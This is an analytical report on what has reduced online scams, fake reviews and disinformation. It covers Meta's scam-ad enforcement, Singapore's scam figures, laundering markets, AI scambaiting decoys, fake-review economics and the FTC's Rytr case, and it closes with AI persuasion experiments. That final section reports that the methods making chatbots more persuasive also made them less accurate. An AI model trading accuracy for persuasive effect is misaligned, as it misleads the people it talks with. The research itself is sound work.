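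Meta called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. In early 2026, a Meta security manager said that "real scams" might have brought in 3–4% of revenue in 2024, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026). That would be $5–7 billion. Meta staff had separately estimated that scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, so the two sides disagree less than the argument over the 10% figure suggests.

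Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If the software correctly estimated a 90% chance for each of 100 advertisers, about 90 fraudsters would keep advertising so that about ten honest businesses could avoid a wrongful ban.

Meta charged higher advertising prices to suspected fraudsters who fell below this threshold. In the profit model, this raises the cost per approach, so it should drive out scams with thin margins and leave the lucrative ones. Meta said its tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

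In the first half of 2025, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. If the $7 billion estimate is right, that is about 4% of what the most suspicious advertisements earned in six months. Meta said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

Meta staff estimated that checking the identity of every advertiser would cost $2 billion and reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion at 2024 levels. They expected fines of up to $1 billion, much less than the checks would cost. Taiwan then threatened a fine of $180,000 for every scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. Staff calculated that these fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply.

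Meta's dealings with Chinese advertisers are a rare case in which enforcement increased and then weakened. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and let in new Chinese agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. The rebound strengthens the evidence that enforcement caused the fall, because a general decline in scams would not have reversed when the team left. Meta said that it had always meant the team to be temporary and that its chief executive had ordered more work against scams everywhere.

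### Making advertisers prove who they are

An identity check makes it harder for a banned advertiser to return under a new name, and gives the police someone to look for. In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, checks immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29%.

Taiwan's digital ministry reported much larger falls over about a year, of 96% for investment scam advertisements and 94% for advertisements that impersonate someone. But these figures cover only two kinds of scam and reflect all of Taiwan's measures, including an AI system that scans Meta's advertisements and a website where people can report them. Meta's figure is therefore the better guide to what identity checks achieve by themselves.

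A reduction of about a third is plausible because verified advertisers break the rules too. An analysis by Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. Suppose that half of all advertising comes from unverified advertisers, who break the rules twice as often. If checks reduced their rate to that of verified advertisers, violations would fall by 33%. A larger reduction requires catching people who pass the check with stolen or forged documents, or who rent someone else's account.

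Counts of scam advertisements can also mislead. When Japanese regulators searched Meta's public advertisement library for scams, Meta staff ran the same searches and deleted what they found. This removed real scams, but it also made scams rarer in the regulators' searches than in what users saw. Reuters found that Meta later used the tactic in other countries. Meta replied that advertisements deleted from the library also disappear from its platforms.

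The checks moved some of the harm abroad. An advertiser can choose several countries at once, and Meta's software divides the budget among them. If a scammer spends $1,000 equally across five countries and the advertisement is blocked in one, the software can spend $250 instead of $200 in each of the other four without the scammer doing anything. Meta staff found this happening with advertisements blocked in Taiwan, and concluded that both the revenue and the harm had moved to other countries.

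In November 2025, a Reuters reporter bought advertisements promising a 10% weekly return, through agencies that charged him $30 or less to set up an account. Meta's system blocked him from targeting Taiwan or Singapore, but more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil saw them.

Checking only some advertisers seems to leave a similar gap within one country. Singapore first let Meta verify only selected advertisers during a six-month trial. Scam reports linked to Facebook advertisements rose by 12% between June and December 2024, so the government ordered Meta to check all advertisers by the end of June 2025, according to Marketing-Interactive (2025).

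An earlier version of these checks in the UK covered only financial advertising. From August 2021, Google required financial advertisers targeting the UK to show that they were authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority or exempt (*Further measures to help fight financial fraud in the UK*). In *Continued investment in measures to help fight financial fraud in the UK*, Google reported a "pronounced decline" in reports of advertisements for financial scams, but gave no figures.

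Some of those scammers may have moved to Meta. In April 2025, Meta staff who had read fraudsters' online discussions concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google. That shows fraudsters had a reason to switch, but not how many did. Counting the same scam advertisements on both platforms before and after Google's rule would show how many moved.

Wider advertiser checks would leave fewer places for scam advertisements to go. Meta (2026) plans for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%, and says the rest will come from low-risk businesses.

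The European Union has also raised the possible cost of inaction. On 3 December 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken EU law by failing to protect users from scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests advertiser verification as one remedy, and the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. Meta's revenue was above $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum would be over $12 billion, more than Meta's estimate of what universal checks would cost. Meta rejected the finding and said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements in a year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Like the number of accounts that AI companies ban, the number of advertisements removed doesn't show how many scam advertisements reached users.

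### Singapore's falling numbers

Singapore is the best place to look for an effect on scams themselves, because it publishes detailed figures and has made platforms, banks and phone companies act. The totals for 2025 come from The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026), and those for early 2026 from Bernama's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026). Figures for the second half of each year are the annual total minus the first-half figure.

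| Period | Scam cases | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 19,665 | −26% |
| July–December 2025 | About 17,700 | −29% |
| January–June 2026 | 16,821 | −14% |

Cases were already falling quickly before the end-of-June 2025 deadline for checking all advertisers, and they fell at about the same rate afterwards. The checks may have helped sustain the decline, but they can't have started it.

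The fall in losses is less certain than the fall in cases. The police reported losses of S$411 million for the first half of 2026, 17.9% below the S$500 million they now report for the first half of 2025. But they initially reported S$456 million for that period, and they may also raise the 2026 figure. Comparing the initial figures for both years gives a fall of only 10%.

Some scams moved to other channels. ScamShield's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025), an official summary, shows that cases starting on social media or messaging platforms fell from 16,084 in the first half of 2024 to 10,583 in the first half of 2025, while those starting with a phone call rose from 2,763 to 3,204. Even if every extra phone scam had moved from an online platform, the increase would offset only 8% of the fall. This fits the research on other crimes, in which displacement is usually smaller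 than the reduction in crime.

Scams on TikTok rose by 37.8% in 2025, while scams on the other platforms fell significantly, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026). TikTok scams had more than doubled in the first half of the year, so their growth must have slowed sharply in the second.

The mix of scams also changed. Impersonation of government officials rose by 123.6% in 2025. Online shopping scams rose by 19.3% in the first half of 2026, according to Marketing-Interactive (2026), but they cost victims about S$2,100 each, compared with S$24,400 for the average scam. A shift towards shopping scams therefore reduces total harm even if the number of cases stays the same.

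The Singapore Police Force credits several measures for the 2026 fall in scams. Its *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) lists orders to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation, restrictions on suspects' use of services such as banking, and a system for disrupting scams early. Inquirer (2026) reports that Singapore also introduced caning for scammers and a 24-hour helpline.

Hong Kong provides a loose comparison. It accepted a voluntary charter from the platforms after Meta lobbied against compulsory checks on financial advertisers. Its fraud cases and losses each fell by only 1% in the first half of 2026, according to TVB News' *HK logs 20,000 scam cases in Jan-Jun, totalling $3.5bn* (2026). The two cities differ in many other policies, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of advertiser checks.

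### Text messages and phone calls

A text message can display a sender's name instead of a number, and a phone may file a fake message from "MyBank" among the real ones. A sender register stops this by reserving each name for the organisation that owns it. Singapore opened a voluntary register in March 2022 and made it compulsory in January 2023, when phone companies began marking messages from unregistered names as likely scams.

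Singapore's communications regulator reported that scams by text message fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. The true effect of the country's register of sender names was probably smaller, because the starting quarter included an exceptional wave of fake messages to customers of the bank OCBC. The register also does not cover messages sent from ordinary numbers or through apps such as WhatsApp.

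Call authentication applies the same idea to phone numbers. Under the US system, STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company attaches a digital signature showing how confident it is that the caller may use the number displayed. The recipient's company checks the signature and can use it to decide whether to label or block the call. Large US phone companies had to adopt the system by mid-2021. Signatures are lost when a call passes through older, non-internet parts of the network, and a scammer who legitimately rents a number can get a valid signature.

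Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about robocalls (automated calls) fell from more than 3.4 million in 2021 to about 1.1 million in 2024. The timing fits, but officials were also pursuing the small phone companies that bring illegal calls into the country, and people may have stopped bothering to complain. Meanwhile, reported losses to text scams grew to $470 million in 2024, more than five times the 2020 figure, possibly in part because scammers switched from calls to texts.

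In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls. Callers therefore need the recipient's consent to use them, with few exceptions. The ruling followed calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary. The ruling can't explain the fall in complaints, which had already dropped to about 1.2 million in 2023. It makes lawsuits easier, but someone who uses a cloned voice to steal money is already breaking more serious laws. It is more likely to influence telemarketers and political consultants than scammers, because they are easier to find and fine.

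### Laundering markets and scam compounds

Scammers need help to cash out. Huione Guarantee, a marketplace on the messaging app Telegram, connected them with launderers and held the money until both sides had done their part. Its sellers also offered stolen personal data and software for scams. In May 2025, the US Treasury proposed cutting off its Cambodian parent, Huione Group, from American banks, saying the group had laundered at least $4 billion since August 2021. Telegram closed the marketplace's channels within two weeks.

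Many of the traders moved to Tudou Guarantee, a similar marketplace that Huione partly owned. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found within weeks that Tudou was handling nearly as much money as Huione had before the closure. The sellers needed only a new chat group and someone to hold the deposits, so replacing the market was much easier than finding a bank willing to serve spam merchants.

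Closing a market can still hurt scammers if launderers then charge more. If the fee rose from 15% to 30% of the money, for example, a scammer would keep 70% instead of 85%, an 18% drop in income. Comparing the fees that launderers advertised before and after the closure would therefore be a better way to measure its effect on scammers than counting the channels closed.

In October 2025, the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that they accused of running scam compounds. American prosecutors charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, and sought to keep about $15 billion in bitcoin already in US custody. The company denied wrongdoing. The bitcoin is worth about twice what Americans reported to the FBI as losses to cryptocurrency investment scams for 2025, although much of its value comes from bitcoin's rise in price. Confiscating it would remove profits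 from past crimes, which could deter other gangs, but wouldn't by itself stop them from using the same methods.

Crackdowns have freed many people from scam compounds. In early 2025, after Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet service to areas across its border, armed groups in Myanmar released about 7,000 people. In October, Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, and more than 1,500 people fled to Thailand. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime warned in April 2025 that earlier crackdowns were pushing the gangs into more remote areas and other parts of the world.

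Executive Order 14390, which President Trump signed in March 2026, makes foreign groups that run such scams a higher priority for US agencies. The FBI's annual figures for 2026 will be the first to cover the months after the order, but they will also reflect the sanctions and raids, as well as scams that began long before any of these measures.

There was no general collapse in scams by mid-2026. If the actions against compounds and launderers had crippled the industry, losses would probably have fallen in most of the countries it targets. In the first half of 2026, losses fell in Singapore, hardly changed in Hong Kong, and stayed at the high level of late 2025 for British authorised push payment scams. Long delays in reporting investment scams could hide some improvement, and losses might have grown without the crackdowns.

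### Do AI decoys work?

Banks and police can freeze a scammer's accounts only if they know which accounts to freeze. Scambaiting, in which a decoy poses as a victim, can reveal those accounts before a real victim pays. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluated a system that did this by email for five months. The system wrote to 2,638 addresses that scammers had used. A model based on ChatGPT then drafted each reply, and a person approved it before it was sent.

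About half of the scammers answered, and many of the rest had already abandoned their addresses. In 466 conversations, or 18% of all those started, the scammer revealed an account for receiving money. Half of these disclosures came within 3.3 days. The defenders sent about 20 messages per disclosure, so if a person spent 30 seconds approving each message, obtaining an account would take ten minutes of work.

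In the last part of the trial, people could edit the model's drafts, but they sent 69% unchanged. Disclosures took 3.8 days on average in this phase, compared with 8.9 without editing, but the phase lasted only 34 days, so the slowest conversations had no time to produce one. Conversations led to a disclosure about as often with editing (17%) as without (18%), which suggests that the edits helped little.

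The system wasted very little of the scammers' time. They sent it 9,320 messages. If each took two minutes, that is about 310 hours, or little more than an hour for each of the roughly 260 chat workers in the Myanmar operation described earlier. About 12% of the replies arrived within a minute, so some may have been automatic and taken none of the scammers' time.

In simulations by Satyam and colleagues, scamming became unprofitable when decoys made up 55–60% of scammers' contacts. Even that share may not be enough in practice, because the model assumes that each exchange with a decoy costs the scammer 5% of what a victim pays. For a $70 scam that would be $3.50, far more than an AI-written message costs.

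In the same simulations, the two purposes of scambaiting, deterring scammers and finding their accounts, conflicted. When decoys are common, scammers become suspicious and leave early, so each decoy obtains less information. The number of accounts revealed per 1,000 conversations rose from 39 when decoys were 10% of contacts to a peak of 81 at 45%, then fell. When the scammer's conversation costs fell to an eighth, profits rose, but decoys obtained an account in 32% of conversations instead of 22%, because the scammer had less reason to give up. This supports the earlier inference that cheap AI conversation makes decoys more useful for finding accounts than for deterrence.

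Identifying a mule account helps defenders less if the scammer can replace it quickly. In the simulations, a gang starts with 50 mule accounts and always runs out because it can't recruit more, as real gangs do. Siadati and colleagues report that the system's operator passed what it learned to banks and the authorities. However, they count how often scammers disclosed accounts, not how many accounts banks closed or payments they stopped, and several scammers may have named the same account. Banks could measure the benefit by comparing how much money accounts reported by decoys and accounts reported by victims had received before they were frozen.

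## What has reduced fake reviews?

Deleting fake reviews promptly has the best evidence. In March 2020 Amazon deleted reviews in bulk, and sellers who had just started buying five-star reviews for their products missed the rise in sales that other sellers who bought reviews got. A US ban on one AI review-writing service lasted about a year and probably made little difference, because ChatGPT could write the same reviews. Regulators in the United States, Britain and Singapore have also acted against businesses that buy or post fake reviews, but the number of cases they bring doesn't show whether fake reviews have become rarer.

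### How sellers buy reviews

A seller who wants a better rating can go to a broker, who finds people to post five-star reviews on a platform such as Amazon or Google. The reviews can raise sales by persuading shoppers and moving the product up the search results.

*Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) found more than 100 Facebook groups where brokers and reviewers met, the largest with almost 200,000 members. Three-quarters of the paid reviewers in the study discovered the trade through targeted advertisements on Facebook, so Facebook earned money from the abuse, as it did from scam advertisements.

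*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) examined the groups that served Amazon sellers. In 2020, about 23 groups were active on an average day, with around 13,000 requests for reviews between them, though some sellers posted in several groups. The reviewer buys the product, gives it five stars and gets a refund through PayPal. Because the purchase is real, Amazon labels the review "verified". Sellers also ask reviewers to find the product by searching for it, wait ten days before posting and add photographs.

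### Why the writing costs so little

He and colleagues work out what one of these reviews costs the seller:

cost = production cost + price × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon's commission) + any cash payment

If a $25 product costs $15 to make, and tax and fees come to about 17.5% of the price, a fake review costs the seller $19.37 when the reviewer gets a refund but no extra cash. Each genuine sale earns the seller $8, so the review pays for itself if it leads to 2.4 extra sales. If the product cost $20 to make, the seller would need 8.1. Buying reviews is therefore most profitable for cheaply made products, which are also more likely to disappoint customers.

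The formula has no separate term for writing because reviewers write in return for the free product. Only about 15% of products also came with a cash payment. These payments averaged $6.24, or less than $1 per review across all products. Even if AI did all the writing and reviewers gave up the cash, the seller in the example would still spend $19.37. AI is a small input that is easy to replace, so restricting it would barely affect this trade.

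AI matters more where a reviewer doesn't have to buy anything. In Singapore, the car-care brand Lambency Detailing admitted posting fake five-star reviews on a motoring website for two years, some of them under real customers' names. According to *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025), a notice from the country's competition regulator, CCCS, the company used ChatGPT to write the reviews and posted them through a link that didn't require an account, so writing was almost the only work involved.

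Where posting does require an account, convincing accounts are harder to get than convincing text. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) describes a larger Singaporean case, in which a broker sold packages of reviews to about 100 businesses for $139 to $219. He used AI to vary the style, add local details and insert small imperfections, and his software modelled new reviews on a business's existing good ones. But he still had to recruit people on Telegram and pay them to post the reviews.

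The FTC's *Complaint* against TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller, describes a similar problem with fake comments on social media. A contractor ran about 176 fake Facebook and Instagram profiles for the company and used ChatGPT to write their comments. By October 2023, only 97 of the profiles still worked. The contractor said 15% of the comments were flagged as fake, which suggests that the platforms were better at catching fake accounts than fake text. However, the contractor had a reason to defend its work. One of TruHeight's owners also complained that the bots didn't sound like real people, so poor writing may have given some accounts away.

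### Do bought reviews raise sales?

To find products whose sellers were buying reviews, He and colleagues sent research assistants into the Facebook groups between October 2019 and June 2020. The assistants picked about 1,500 products at random, and the researchers tracked each product's reviews, price and sales rank on Amazon. The median product had 45 reviews and 4.5 stars when the assistants first saw it in a group, so most of the products were neither new nor badly rated.

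After sellers began recruiting paid reviewers, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. It's unclear how much of the sales increase the reviews caused, because paid reviewers made some of the purchases and many sellers cut prices or advertised more at the same time.

Amazon's bulk deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020 provided a better test. Sellers who started recruiting reviewers around that time tried to buy reviews but gained few or none. The researchers compared 74 of these sellers' products with similar products whose sellers had started recruiting at other times. The sales rank of the 74 products worsened by about 22%, while that of the others improved by about 16%. Sales rank is a product's position on Amazon's bestseller list, so sales didn't necessarily change by the same percentages.

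The purge came as the pandemic was disrupting shopping, which could have distorted the comparison. But when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the difference disappeared. Since the later date also fell during the pandemic, the purge is the more likely explanation.

| Measure | While the seller bought reviews | After the seller stopped |
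|---|---|---|
| New reviews per week | Nearly doubled | Fell |
| Average rating of new reviews | Rose by about 0.1 stars for two weeks | Fell below its earlier level |
| Sales | Rose | Fell |
| Position in search results | Improved | Mostly kept its improvement for two months |

After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, their products' share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when sellers began recruiting reviewers, one-star ratings made up more than 20% of the total two months after recruitment ended. This is evidence against some economists' argument that fake reviews can work like advertising, by helping good new products get noticed. If that were so, these products should have kept their high ratings once real customers tried them. Some customers may have given one star to pull down a rating they thought was too high, but that also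 suggests they felt misled.

The figures above come from a 2021 version of the paper. He and colleagues published the final version in *Marketing Science* in 2022.

### Deleting reviews sooner

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products in the study, but often too late to prevent them from helping the sellers. Half of the deleted reviews stayed up for more than 53 days, while half of the sellers' recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less.

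Deleting fake reviews faster would make buying them less profitable. If Amazon removed half of the bought reviews before any shopper saw them, each remaining review would have to bring in 4.8 extra sales instead of 2.4 for the seller to break even. Deleting the same number three months later would hardly affect the seller's profit.

The March 2020 purge shows that deletion can remove the benefit sellers get from fake reviews, but it doesn't show that deletion persuades them to stop. The purge was brief, and sellers were still posting thousands of requests a week in the Facebook groups that autumn. Sellers who expected prompt deletion all year would have more reason to give up.

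Brokers can also stay in business when platforms delete some of their reviews. The Singaporean broker promised to replace up to 30% of the reviews a customer bought if platforms removed them, which suggests that he could replace a review cheaply. At his prices, a platform would probably have to delete far more than 30% of his reviews to put him out of business.

He et al. suggest also lowering products that bought reviews in the search results, because these products kept their better positions long after their sales had fallen. Deleting the reviews doesn't seem to remove that benefit. But if a platform demoted products on weak evidence, it could hurt honest sellers or encourage sellers to buy obvious fake reviews for a competitor's product.

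### Can readers or software spot the fakes?

The reviews that Amazon deleted were longer on average than the ones it kept and had nearly twice as many photographs, and 98% of them came from verified purchases. These features make a review look trustworthy. Deletion doesn't prove that a review was fake, but the pattern fits what sellers asked for. It also supports the view in *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, that public awareness campaigns do little against fake reviews.

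Software that looks for AI-written text can overcount it when most reviews are written by people. Suppose AI wrote 5% of a site's reviews, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the human ones. It would flag 9.25% of all reviews, nearly twice the true share, and people would have written about half of the flagged reviews. Even an accurate count of AI-written reviews wouldn't be a count of fakes, because an honest customer may use a chatbot to tidy up a review and a paid reviewer may write one without AI.

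Detectors can also perform better in tests than in use. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021) examines two possible reasons: where the reviews come from and whether the writer owns the product. For example, if the genuine reviews in a test come from Amazon and the fake ones from volunteers, software can score well just by telling the two sources apart. Paid reviewers on Amazon do own the product, so they can describe it accurately.

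Tracing reviewers' accounts avoids some of these problems. A person who reviews for many sellers links products that otherwise have little in common. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) uses such links, with data from the same Facebook groups, to identify products whose sellers buy reviews. Amazon's 2020 purge also seems to have relied on accounts, since the deleted reviews came disproportionately from particular reviewers. Better AI writing doesn't hide these links, but a broker can hide them by using each account less often.

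### The dispute over Rytr

In September 2024, the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing service included a tool for generating reviews and testimonials. The FTC said the tool produced reviews with details that would be untrue for the people who posted them, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. It argued that the tool had little or no legitimate use, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC banned it from selling any service dedicated to or promoted for writing reviews.

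FTC commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that the same reasoning would condemn anyone who makes "pencils, paper, printers, computers, smartphones" or other tools that someone might use to deceive.

A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC reversed the ban. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognises three situations in which a supplier is responsible for giving others the means to deceive: when it provides the deceptive material itself, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows (or has reason to know) that a customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC concluded that none applied to Rytr. In its original complaint, the FTC hadn't alleged that anyone had published a false review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew of one, and it had accepted that the tool could draft an honest review for a customer to edit.

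The original complaint had also called the service unfair. A finding of unfairness requires substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and the benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has now found no evidence of such harm, and said the ban burdened AI innovation. The reversal was its first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

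These legal arguments about one complaint don't settle whether restricting such tools would reduce fake reviews. Banning one specialised product probably wouldn't, because TruHeight's contractor and Lambency both used ChatGPT, which the ban didn't affect. But Ferguson's comparison with pencils overlooks that a pencil maker can't see what its customers write, whereas Rytr could see from its records which accounts had produced thousands of reviews. Limiting those accounts would have inconvenienced few honest customers, although a broker could have divided the work among several accounts or services.

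### Punishing the businesses that use fake reviews

Ferguson supported action against businesses that deceive customers with fake reviews. In April 2026, four months after he and Meador had set aside the Rytr ban, they praised the case against TruHeight in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson and Meador, 2026). The FTC alleged that TruHeight's employees had written reviews posing as delighted parents, and that the company had offered customers free products or discounts for five-star reviews.

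The case relied partly on a rule that took effect in October 2024. The rule bans fake reviews, rewards for reviews that express a particular opinion, and the suppression of negative reviews, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. If a bought review of the $25 product led to five extra sales, for a profit of $20.63, a 1-in-2,600 chance of the maximum penalty would be enough to cancel that profit.

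Actual penalties have been much smaller than the maximum. The FTC announced that TruHeight and its two owners had agreed to pay $750,000, which also settled the claims about children's height. The company had taken in millions of dollars since 2020, and its website had carried several thousand five-star reviews, an unknown number of them fake. Many sellers are also hard for US regulators to reach. He and colleagues could match about 70% of the products they studied to a seller in US trademark records, and 84% of those sellers were in China.

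The FTC has been slow to enforce the rule. By December 2025, it had alleged a violation in one case, which was mainly about false earnings claims, according to DLA Piper (2025). That month it sent warning letters to ten companies. A complaint against Premium Home Service followed the TruHeight case in May 2026, as described in Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. In October, the FTC (2026) included fake reviews in a suit over a government impersonation scheme.

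The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews, undisclosed paid reviews and the hiding of negative ones since April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces it, opened its first five investigations of reviews under the Act in March 2026. They cover a range of practices, according to Lewis Silkin's *The UK consumer law revolution* (2026):

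| Company | What the CMA is investigating |
|---|---|
| Autotrader and Feefo | Whether one-star reviews were left out of car dealers' ratings |
| Dignity | Whether the funeral company asked staff to post positive reviews |
| Just Eat | Whether its rating system inflated restaurants' and grocers' scores |
| Pasta Evangelists | Whether it offered undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews |

None of these practices depends on AI. All five investigations were still open in October 2026, according to the CMA update *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026). The CMA also expects businesses that host reviews to have effective systems for preventing misleading ones. These systems could stop fake reviews whose buyers are abroad.

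In Singapore, the 45 businesses that admitted buying reviews from the broker must find and remove them, and display an apology for six months on their websites, on social media and at their premises. For a hair salon or a restaurant, the damage to its reputation could outweigh what it gained from a $219 package. The broker has promised to stop and must also publish an apology.

Amazon has sued the brokers, and after one of the lawsuits Facebook took down most of the groups described in *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services*. The removals may not have lasted, because He and colleagues had seen such groups reappear quickly after Facebook deleted them. Osborne reports that brokers were still operating openly in 2026, often through Facebook. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding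 against the company.

None of these lawsuits, fines and apologies came with a count of fake reviews before and after. Researchers could better estimate their effect by returning to the groups where sellers recruit reviewers and recording how many reviews sellers request and how much they offer to pay. If a crackdown made reviewers harder to find, sellers would have to offer more than a refund.

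## Is disinformation limited by supply or by demand?

False content is plentiful, and readers' attention is usually scarcer. After a Russian-linked website adopted AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day, but readers found them no more persuasive than the old ones. Conversations with AI have changed opinions substantially in experiments, though the researchers paid people to take part and most of the effect faded within months. Cutting off advertising income can hurt people who spread falsehoods for money, but it hardly affects campaigns that want votes or governments that want influence.

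### Three kinds of producer

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) divide the producers of misinformation into people who want clicks, partisans who want their side to win, and states. Each group has a different payoff, so different measures can reduce each one.

| Producer | Payoff | Measures that could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of false-news sites | Advertising income | Removing advertisements |
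| Campaigns and their supporters | Votes | Fines, prosecution, damage to reputation |
| States | Influence | Removing accounts, exposing operations, sanctions |

In this field, "demand" usually means the audience's appetite for false stories, rather than the producer's demand for AI tools. The two are connected, because propagandists have less reason to pay for software that writes more stories if nobody wants the ones they already have.

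### The argument that attention is the limit

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that a larger supply of misinformation will increase consumption only if people can't already find as much as they want. They see no sign of a shortage. False stories are free and easy to find, but the average internet user sees very few of them. A small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions seeks them out. Conspiracy theories are available online all over the world, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

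They make a similar argument about quality. Propagandists have been able to make convincing images with Photoshop for decades, but often don't. Reliable news is also far more common than misinformation, so AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to favor misinformation overall.

Their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, so AI could matter more elsewhere. They also set aside as speculation the possibility of chatbots befriending people and then feeding them falsehoods.

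Kapoor and Narayanan tested the argument on 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections, collected by the magazine *Wired*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. In the other 39 cases, making similar content without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. The News Literacy Project, which collected falsehoods about the US election, found "cheap fakes" made with ordinary editing seven times as often as AI-generated content.

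This review works best for single videos and recordings that attracted press attention. Journalists are less likely to notice thousands of AI-written posts. Cost also matters more in bulk. $200 for one fake video is trivial to a campaign, but 1,000 of them would cost $200,000.

Some campaigns may have held back because they feared the consequences. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that, to limit legal and reputational risks, influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious or used it to promote someone. It disputes the view that quality, cost and distribution are the main limits on deepfakes.

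Political messages rarely change the votes of the people who see them. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a review of 40 field experiments in which contact and advertising by US campaigns had an average effect of zero on which candidates people chose in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Removing political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election also had no detectable effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates.

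### What a Russian-linked site gained from AI

DC Weekly was part of a Russian influence operation and posed as an American news site with fictional journalists. Until September 2023, it copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the American partisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media, and told the model which side to favour. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues examined 22,889 articles from before and after the change in *Generative propaganda* (2025).

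| Outcome | Change after the site adopted AI |
|---|---|
| Output | 2.4 times as many articles a day |
| Topics | More varied, with more about guns, crime and international news |
| Persuasiveness of an article | No significant change |
| Credibility of the site | No significant change |
| Reach | Not compared |
| Effect on votes | Not measured |

The researchers measured persuasiveness by showing 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. AI may not account for all of the rise in output, because the operators could have changed other things at the same time. But the comparison leaves out the two slow months just before the change, and including them would have exaggerated the rise.

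The site helped to spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Its biggest success accused President Zelenskyy of buying luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated it. To reach a large audience, this story needed well-known people to repeat it, not a large number of articles on the site. The thousands of other articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper. AI helped to fill the site's pages, but the site had previously filled them by copying, which costs almost nothing.

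AI gave the operators of DC Weekly a wider choice of material. A site that copies articles needs sources that already share its slant, whereas one that rewrites them can use almost any newspaper. Closing a few partisan sites would have left DC Weekly short of articles before it used AI, but not afterwards.

### How persuasive is a conversation with AI?

Experiments published since 2025 have tested the kind of AI persuasion that Simon, Altay and Mercier left out, although most involved a single conversation rather than a relationship. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in conversations with nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. Depending on the model, a conversation changed opinions 41% or 52% more than a 200-word message. Tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.43 points on a 100-point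 scale. The most effective instruction to the models was to provide facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) also found that tailoring made no clear difference. Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, it found no clear advantage for conversation over a single generic message. All but one of its AI treatments shifted attitudes, by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

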